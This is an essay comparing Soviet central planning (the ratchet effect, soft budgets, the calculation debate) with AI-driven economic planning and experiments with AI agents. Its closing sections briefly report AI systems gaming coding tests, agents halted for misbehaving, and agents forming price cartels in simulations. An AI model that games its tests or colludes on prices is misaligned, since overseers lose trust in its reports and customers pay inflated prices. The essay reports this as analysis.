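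Stalin knew that reports were unreliable. In his letters, he complained of "paper fulfillment" and demanded committees to check whether officials had carried out his orders. What officials told him also depended on their jobs. Sergo Ordzhonikidze led the campaign against disloyal managers while he ran the party's control commission, then defended managers once he became minister of heavy industry. Lazar Kaganovich began demanding more rails and investment as soon as he became transport minister.

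A request for an easier target could also be an honest warning. Regional party secretaries usually fought for lower grain collection targets. According to Gregory and Harrison, the first secretary in Ukraine did not, and Ukraine lost millions of people in the famine of 1932–33.

Officials mostly allocated resources by intuition, precedent and common sense, and those at the top often broke their own rules. Secrecy made the rules harder to follow. Between 1930 and 1941, the government published almost 4,000 decrees and issued more than 28,000 secret ones.

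According to Boettke and colleagues, Heilbroner wrote in 1990 that Mises had been right. The Soviet record fits Mises's prediction, but it is a poor test of the theory. Mises and Lange both imagined a board of experts trying to make people better off, whereas Gregory and Harrison describe a regime indifferent to calculation and preoccupied with punishing its enemies. The Soviet Union also never adopted Lange's pricing rule.

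### The ratchet effect

If a factory beats its target, planners conclude that it can produce more and raise the next target. This *ratchet effect* can discourage good results. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (Bain, Miller and colleagues) analyses a manager who gets a fixed bonus for reaching the target and an extra reward for exceeding it.

Suppose the bonus is 100 roubles, plus 2 roubles for each tonne above the target, which starts at 100 tonnes. Good ore lets the factory produce 120 tonnes this year, but it can produce only 110 in each of the next two years. Whenever the factory beats its target, its output becomes the new target, and targets never fall.

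| Output in year 1 | Bonus in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 tonnes | 140 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| 110 tonnes | 120 | 100 | 100 | 320 |

The manager earns 180 roubles more by leaving ten tonnes unproduced. Planners then see 110 tonnes every year and take that to be the limit, because they have no record of the ten tonnes that could have been produced.

A weaker ratchet can remove the incentive to hold back. If the target rises by only half the excess, a manager who produces 120 tonnes in the first year earns 340 roubles over three years, compared with 335 for producing 110. A manager who expects to change jobs after a year will also produce 120 tonnes and leave the next manager with an impossible target.

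Economists disagreed about whether planners behaved this way. In 1980, David Granick used statistics to argue that Soviet planners did not raise targets in response to good performance. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* disputes this with East German data, which show that planners adjusted targets after the event, partly in response to performance. It also argues that Granick's Soviet sources point to a ratchet. Evidence about how planners set targets doesn't show how much output managers held back, which is harder to measure because managers had reason to hide it.

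*Ratchet Effect*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that the ratchet effect survived when Soviet reformers extended the plan period to five years in the 1980s. Fixing targets for longer should let managers keep the rewards of a good year, but bonuses still depended mostly on annual targets, and managers still relied on other enterprises for their supplies.

### Losses that change nothing

An accurate record of a loss does little good if nobody has to act on it. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term *soft budget constraint* for cases where an organisation expects someone else to cover its losses. Suppose a factory spends 100 million roubles and sells its output for 80 million. The government can cover the loss with a subsidy, a tax cut, a higher official price or a loan that it doesn't expect the factory to repay, and the factory makes the same loss again the next year.

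Soft budgets also weaken Lange's rule, which relies on buyers cutting back when prices rise. In the steel example, factories wanted 80 tonnes at a price of 10. If the government pays their bills, they may want 80 tonnes at any price. With k = 0.1, the price then settles at about 26.7 instead of 20, and the mills produce 80 tonnes instead of 60. The last tonne costs about 26.7 roubles to make, but a factory spending its own money would have paid only 10 for it. The board would see no sign of this waste in the warehouse, because supply equals demand.

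Gregory and Harrison trace the Soviet version to Stalin's industrialisation drive and his inability to commit to financial discipline. A threat to close a factory is hard to believe when other factories depend on its output, and managers can work this out before they overspend. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny suggested in 1992 that officials created shortages to profit from corruption, but the survey found no support for this in the archives.

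Firms in market economies can have soft budgets too, especially if they are large or state-owned. For example, the US government rescued General Motors in 2008 and 2009. The rescue only partly softened the company's budget, because General Motors still went through bankruptcy, closed plants and left its old shareholders with almost nothing. A start-up can lose money for years without having a soft budget, as long as its investors are willing to stop funding it.

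Punishing every loss would be a mistake as well. Hayek pointed out that even the best entrepreneurs sometimes lose heavily, and that managers will avoid worthwhile risks if officials decide afterwards whether a loss was excusable. In a market, people who keep losing their own money eventually have none left to risk. This limits the damage from bad plans without anyone judging the plans, but it also stops some people who had good plans and bad luck.

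### What market prices leave out

Profit is an imperfect measure of a plan even under hard budget constraints. Mises gave the example of a waterworks that would spoil a waterfall. Its accounts could include the lost tourist trade, but not the lost beauty. He didn't think this was a serious problem, because people can weigh beauty against money directly.

Profit and loss work as feedback only if the people who make a decision also bear its losses. Suppose a mill makes a profit of $100 a day, and its waste costs fishermen downstream $150 a day. The mill's accounts show a success, although the mill and the fishermen together are $50 a day worse off.

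Current prices can also mislead investors about the future. Lange argued that they reflect today's conditions, but a large investment changes incomes, production methods and what people want. He noted that people had no demand for television sets until there was a television industry. The Lucas critique is a similar argument about government policy. Lange therefore wanted planners to base long-term investment decisions on calculated future prices, but those prices would depend on forecasts that could also be wrong.

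A government can correct the mill's accounts by charging it $150 a day, a figure officials can estimate from the price of the lost fish. The waterfall's beauty has no market price, so officials who want to charge the waterworks for it must choose a value themselves.

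## Comparing learned systems with economic planners

In 1967, Lange expected a computer to solve a planned economy's equations in less than a second. Supporters of planning now make similar claims for machine learning. Their critics reply that calculation was never the main difficulty. Planners face at least four obstacles, and two factories that make knife handles and blades can illustrate all of them.

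| Obstacle | Example | Can more computing reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing a plan | Working out how each factory should divide its day | Yes |
| Collecting existing knowledge | Learning that the eastern factory can make 60 handles a day | Partly |
| Discovering new knowledge | Finding a way to make 80 handles a day | Partly, alongside experiments |
| Getting honest reports and effort | Persuading the manager to admit to 60 and make the right parts | Very little |

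### Computing a plan

The standard algorithm for linear programming can be very slow in the worst case, but most real problems are easier. *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) reports tests in which the algorithm's running time grew roughly as n³, where n is the size of the problem. Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist who supports planning, tested his own algorithm and suggests its running time grows as n log n.

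Suppose each algorithm can plan 20,000 products in one second. For a country with 200 million products, the standard algorithm would take about 32,000 years and Cockshott's a little over five hours. Cockshott projected that a supercomputer could plan that many products for five successive years in 22 minutes. This projection is an extrapolation, because researchers had only computed plans for small test economies.

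A useful plan would also need more detail. Dapprich's model sets totals for whole sectors, not for particular firms or places. If every product needed a separate plan in each of 1,000 places, a 22-minute calculation would take about three weeks, even if computing time grew only as n log n. Dapprich and Greenwood suggest that planners might keep up with changing conditions by redoing the calculation every day, but they could not do this if it took three weeks. Faster computers would reduce the time.

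Some opponents of planning concede much of this. Megger (2025) sides with Hayek in *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems* but accepts that an algorithm could work out what a given stock of resources can produce, even without prices. He thinks Mises put too much weight on the need for a common unit.

The economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela object that planners would first have to learn which of the many workable methods are worth using. Dapprich and Greenwood answer that optimisation does this. If a factory could either stamp or forge its blades, planners would enter both methods and the program would choose the cheaper combination for the whole economy. This is a good answer for the methods planners have entered, but the program can't choose a method that nobody has entered.

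### Collecting what people already know

Hayek thought that people could not pass on much of their economic knowledge. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI is changing this. A shopkeeper might once have known far more than a distant executive about which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn such things from its sales data.

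They support the argument with a model of a headquarters and two local managers. Joint control of both managers' assets multiplies the return on each manager's effort by λ, while a manager working without headquarters gets only a fraction α of the usual return. If nothing prevents headquarters from using the local assets, central ownership is sure to produce more whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

Suppose a café manager could get a fifth of the return on their own. Central ownership is then better if coordination multiplies the return by more than 1.6. But if the café is worthless without knowledge that only the manager has, headquarters gains nothing from owning the ovens. Local ownership is then better because it gives the manager more reason to keep learning what the neighbourhood wants. AI strengthens the case for central ownership by turning that knowledge into data that headquarters can own.

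AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local owners. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, notes that a franchise's headquarters has its own unwritten skills in marketing and supply. If AI gives café owners those skills, they may not need the franchise. He also doubts that a model of one organisation supports conclusions about socialism. Given his examples, it is hard to predict whether AI will centralise or decentralise control, even within companies.

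Some knowledge is available, but nobody would think to record it. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* gives the example of Sarah, who needs a car to get to work. Her best plan depends on the local mechanic being her uncle, who would give her a discount. A planner with her bank records and location history could still miss this, but Sarah uses it without telling anyone.

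Bad data can be worse than missing data. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, Gmeiner and Harper note that a planner's decisions create the data for its next decisions, so an error in one industry can spread to the industries it supplies. They expect AI to plan better than people in some respects, but conclude that it would still fail because of unreliable information.

### Discovering what nobody knows yet

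Supporters of planning have a way to follow changes in taste. In the version Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell proposed in 1993, workers receive tokens that they can spend but not pass on. Shops adjust the token prices by trial and error, as in Lange's scheme. Planners then compare each price with the cost of production. If a loaf costs 3 tokens to make and sells out at any price below 4, they order more bread. If a cake costs 5 to make and sells only at 4, they order fewer cakes.

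Raising prices when goods sell out would help a bread shop that has no record of how much more its customers wanted. The price of bread would rise until the shop stopped selling out, and the increase would indicate the unmet demand. Machine learning could improve this system by forecasting demand instead of assuming that next month will resemble this one.

However, a product that doesn't exist has no price to adjust. Megger quotes Boettke and Candela, who describe the economic problem as finding the means "to satisfy an undefined set of ends". He adds that people often form their preferences only when they have to choose, so a planner could not collect them beforehand. He argues that no algorithm can solve this problem.

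That conclusion seems too strong. A bread shop can make a useful forecast without reproducing its customers' thoughts, and entrepreneurs also have to guess what people will want. The economist Robert Murphy argued that planners would have to consider infinitely many possible products, including holidays on Mars. Cottrell, Cockshott and a colleague replied that people in a market can't consider infinitely many products either, because there are a finite number of entrepreneurs with a finite number of ideas.

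Martinelli thinks the difference is that entrepreneurs can set new goals, while governments and AI systems can only pursue goals that come from their members, developers, users or data. For example, an entrepreneur who decides to import copper makes shipping traffic in the Suez Canal newly relevant to the business.

The experiments with AI agents make this distinction look less sharp. When Bottleneck Labs told seven agents to make money, one decided to rewrite résumés and another to review software. Martinelli similarly describes entrepreneurs as people who invent smaller goals in pursuit of profit. The test shows that AI systems can choose a line of business, but since none of the agents found a paying customer, it doesn't show that they can choose a good one.

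AI can also help discover production methods, as GPT-5 did when it proposed cheaper mixtures for making protein. But people chose that goal, and laboratory tests were needed to find out which mixtures worked. More computing power can help researchers design better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. A planned economy would still need a way to let people try ideas that the planner expects to fail.

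Gmeiner and Harper doubt that a planned economy would have room for new businesses, because a planner needs software that detects departures from the plan, and a new business is one. They note that China avoided this problem by letting firms produce for the market once they had met the state's goals, which meant leaving part of the economy unplanned.

Relying on AI could also reduce the supply of new knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which people put less effort into learning when AI gives them accurate advice. If the advice is accurate enough and people's effort responds strongly to it, general knowledge eventually disappears. This is a theoretical possibility rather than a forecast, and it applies to market economies too.

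### Getting people to tell the truth

If the eastern factory's manager reports a capacity of 50 handles a day instead of the true 60, a faster computer will find the best plan for 50. More sensors might help, since a power meter would show that the machines stood idle for a sixth of the day, but the manager could respond by running the machines without making anything.

Gmeiner and Harper expect this kind of behaviour throughout an AI-planned economy, and compare it to drivers putting mannequins in the passenger seat to use carpool lanes. If the plan determines who gets resources, feeding it false information becomes one of the few ways to get ahead. The programmers would also have their own interests, and elected officials would depend on them to explain what the system was doing.

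Dapprich and Greenwood acknowledge that the main proposals for computer planning don't solve this problem. They suggest that a local manager could use shadow prices to judge what resources are worth elsewhere, and could receive extra consumer goods for managing well. But someone would have to measure the manager's performance, and the manager could try to influence that measurement too. Megger adds that planners don't risk their own property, so they may take less care than an owner would.

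Some socialists want to do without a central planner. In New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*, Evgeny Morozov argues for public control of what he calls *feedback infrastructure*, the digital systems that collect information about what people want and do. He wants to use these systems to match people who have a problem with people who can solve it, without a market.

Morozov's main example for the economy as a whole comes from the economist Daniel Saros. Worker-run producers would list their goods in a public catalogue, and consumers would register what they needed for the next production period. People could still buy other things, but they would get a larger bonus if their purchases matched what they had registered.

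The bonus gives people a reason to predict carefully, but it could also distort the results. Suppose someone registers ten loaves, later wants twelve, and buys only ten to protect the bonus. The catalogue would show a perfect forecast but miss the demand for two more loaves. The system would have helped to make its own prediction come true, like the bank whose high interest rate makes default more likely.

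### What would count as success

The two sides also disagree about what planning should achieve. Dapprich and Greenwood want a plan to meet its targets at the lowest cost, and they want those targets to follow consumers' preferences. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig judge an arrangement by how much it gives headquarters and the managers to share. Morozov would also judge an economy by how well it notices and solves social problems, such as climate change.

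Critics of planning judge it against the market. Martinelli would require a planned economy to give each of 1,000 people the exact car they would have bought in a free market. That is a demanding test, because many ventures fail in real markets. Gmeiner and Harper report that about 40% of new consumer products fail, and that only half of the American businesses founded in 2012 lasted five years. They argue that markets do better than planners because markets correct such failures quickly. On that view, a planner needs to recognise bad projects and close them, which the soft budget constraint makes difficult.

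Gmeiner and Harper would test an AI-planned economy by whether its results are indistinguishable from a market's. They point out that a fully planned economy would leave no market to compare it with, and suggest asking instead whether people cooperate willingly and feel no more coerced than they would in a market. People who have lived only under the plan might find it hard to compare their experience with life in a market.

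None of the proposals for planning a whole economy has passed a test on a real one. Chile began a computerised system called Cybersyn in 1972, but the coup of 1973 ended it before anyone could judge the results. Martinelli describes everything since then as theoretical. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite early evidence largely consistent with their prediction that firms will grow larger and industries more concentrated, but those firms still buy and sell in markets.

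A trial in part of an economy would be easier than one across the whole economy. A government could let a planning system run a chain of state shops in some towns, chosen at random, and compare them with similar shops elsewhere. This would test the forecasts, the algorithm and perhaps the managers' honesty, but not whether planning can replace markets, because the system could copy market prices from nearby shops. The same objection applies to supporters of planning who cite Walmart's size, because Walmart can also use market prices.

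### Missing information and gamed targets

Many of the planners' problems also appear when people test AI agents. Most of the comparisons below are inferences from the two sets of evidence, and the rest come directly from sources.

Both planners and AI agents can work from records that look complete but lack a crucial fact. The Stockholm café's agent bought eggs when the café had no stove to cook them on, which any barista could have told it. Similarly, the eastern factory's manager could have corrected the planners' figure for handles.

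But the baristas had no reason to hide the missing stove, while the manager benefits from hiding spare capacity. Asking the staff before each order might have prevented the café's mistake, whereas asking the manager more often would only produce the same false answer. Missing data is easier to deal with when nobody benefits from its absence. For example, the bread shop could find out how much demand it was missing by stocking more for a day.

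Factory managers and AI agents can both game their targets, as Soviet footwear and GPT-5.6 Sol's coding tests show. Gmeiner and Harper predict that managers would manipulate an AI planner. An economy run by such a planner could have both problems if the planner also learned to exploit flaws in its own goals.

The remedies differ, however. Testers can correct a faulty test, restore an earlier copy of the model and run the test again. A factory manager, by contrast, remembers that planners raised the target after last year's good result and holds back this year. An agent that starts each test with no memory of earlier ones can't learn to hold back in this way during the tests, though training on the results could teach it something similar. A shop agent that keeps records for months is more like the manager.

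### Who pays, and who bears the mistakes

The computing for Bottleneck Labs' seven agents cost more than their budgets, and the agents did not pay for it. This resembles a state factory whose losses the government covers. In both cases, the decision-maker sees accounts that leave out part of the cost.

But Kornai's soft budget constraint works because the manager expects a rescue. Nobody has shown that the agents used more computing because someone else was paying, and they may have had no information about the bill. Expecting someone else to pay is more likely to affect the people who deploy an agent, such as employees whose company pays for unlimited use. A tester could isolate any effect on the agents themselves by giving identical agents the same task, charging the computing to only some of their accounts, and telling each agent whether its account will be charged.

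Subsidies can hide costs from the company as well. New Left Review reports that some observers use the term "Gosplan 2.0", after the Soviet planning agency, to compare late Soviet prices with those of digital services that investors subsidise so heavily that nobody knows what they cost. Suppose an AI company charges a shop $2 a day for an agent that costs $3 a day to run, and the agent adds $2.50 to the shop's daily profit. The shop gains 50 cents a day, but the shop and the AI company together lose 50 cents. Investors can end such a subsidy more easily than a government can close a factory that others depend on.

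Martinelli directly compares trial-and-error pricing with machine learning. In Lange's scheme, each factory handles a small part of the plan and reports its shortages and surpluses to the factories it deals with. Managers then adjust the flow of goods between them. A neural network also consists of many simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. Martinelli adds that a network could simulate the economy's trials hundreds of times a second, so planners wouldn't have to make every mistake in the real economy.

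Training a neural network and adjusting official prices can both overshoot if each correction is too large. But training usually calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the error, while a planning board that sees a shortage of steel doesn't know whether the price of steel or the price of coal is wrong. A network can also make a million bad guesses during training without harming anyone, whereas a bad official price can leave factories without steel. Testing prices in a simulator would avoid that harm only to the extent that the simulator is accurate, and much of its data would come from factory managers.

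### Where the comparison breaks down

A shop agent has an advantage over a national planner because other people set most of the prices it faces. When the Stockholm café spent $15,000 with suppliers and took in $9,000, its agent could not erase the loss by declaring ingredients cheaper. A national planner could halve the official price of ingredients, which would turn the $6,000 loss into a $1,500 profit without improving how the café operated.

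This power over prices makes a planner's results harder to trust even if the planner is honest. It may have a good reason to lower the price of flour, but the change also alters the figures people use to judge its earlier decisions. An outside auditor could help detect manipulation by recalculating the results at the old prices, but this wouldn't show whether the old prices were right.

Experiments with agents are also easier to stop and repeat than national plans. Bottleneck Labs halted two of its agents when they misbehaved, and Andon Labs replayed the same request to a radio station with several models. Nobody can replay a country's harvest under a different plan, and stopping a national plan halfway leaves factories waiting for parts. Gmeiner and Harper suggest that an AI planner should make only small changes in each period, as a company releases a new system to a few customers first.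 Small changes limit the damage, but their effects are harder to detect.

The shop agent's advantage could shrink as more businesses use AI. An agent running one bakery in a town can learn about costs and demand from its rivals' prices, because the rivals set them independently. If copies of the agent run every bakery, those prices all reflect the same judgement and the same mistakes. The copies might also keep prices high together, as agents did when they formed cartels in Andon Labs' simulations. Customers would have nowhere else in town to buy bread, so each bakery could still report a profit.
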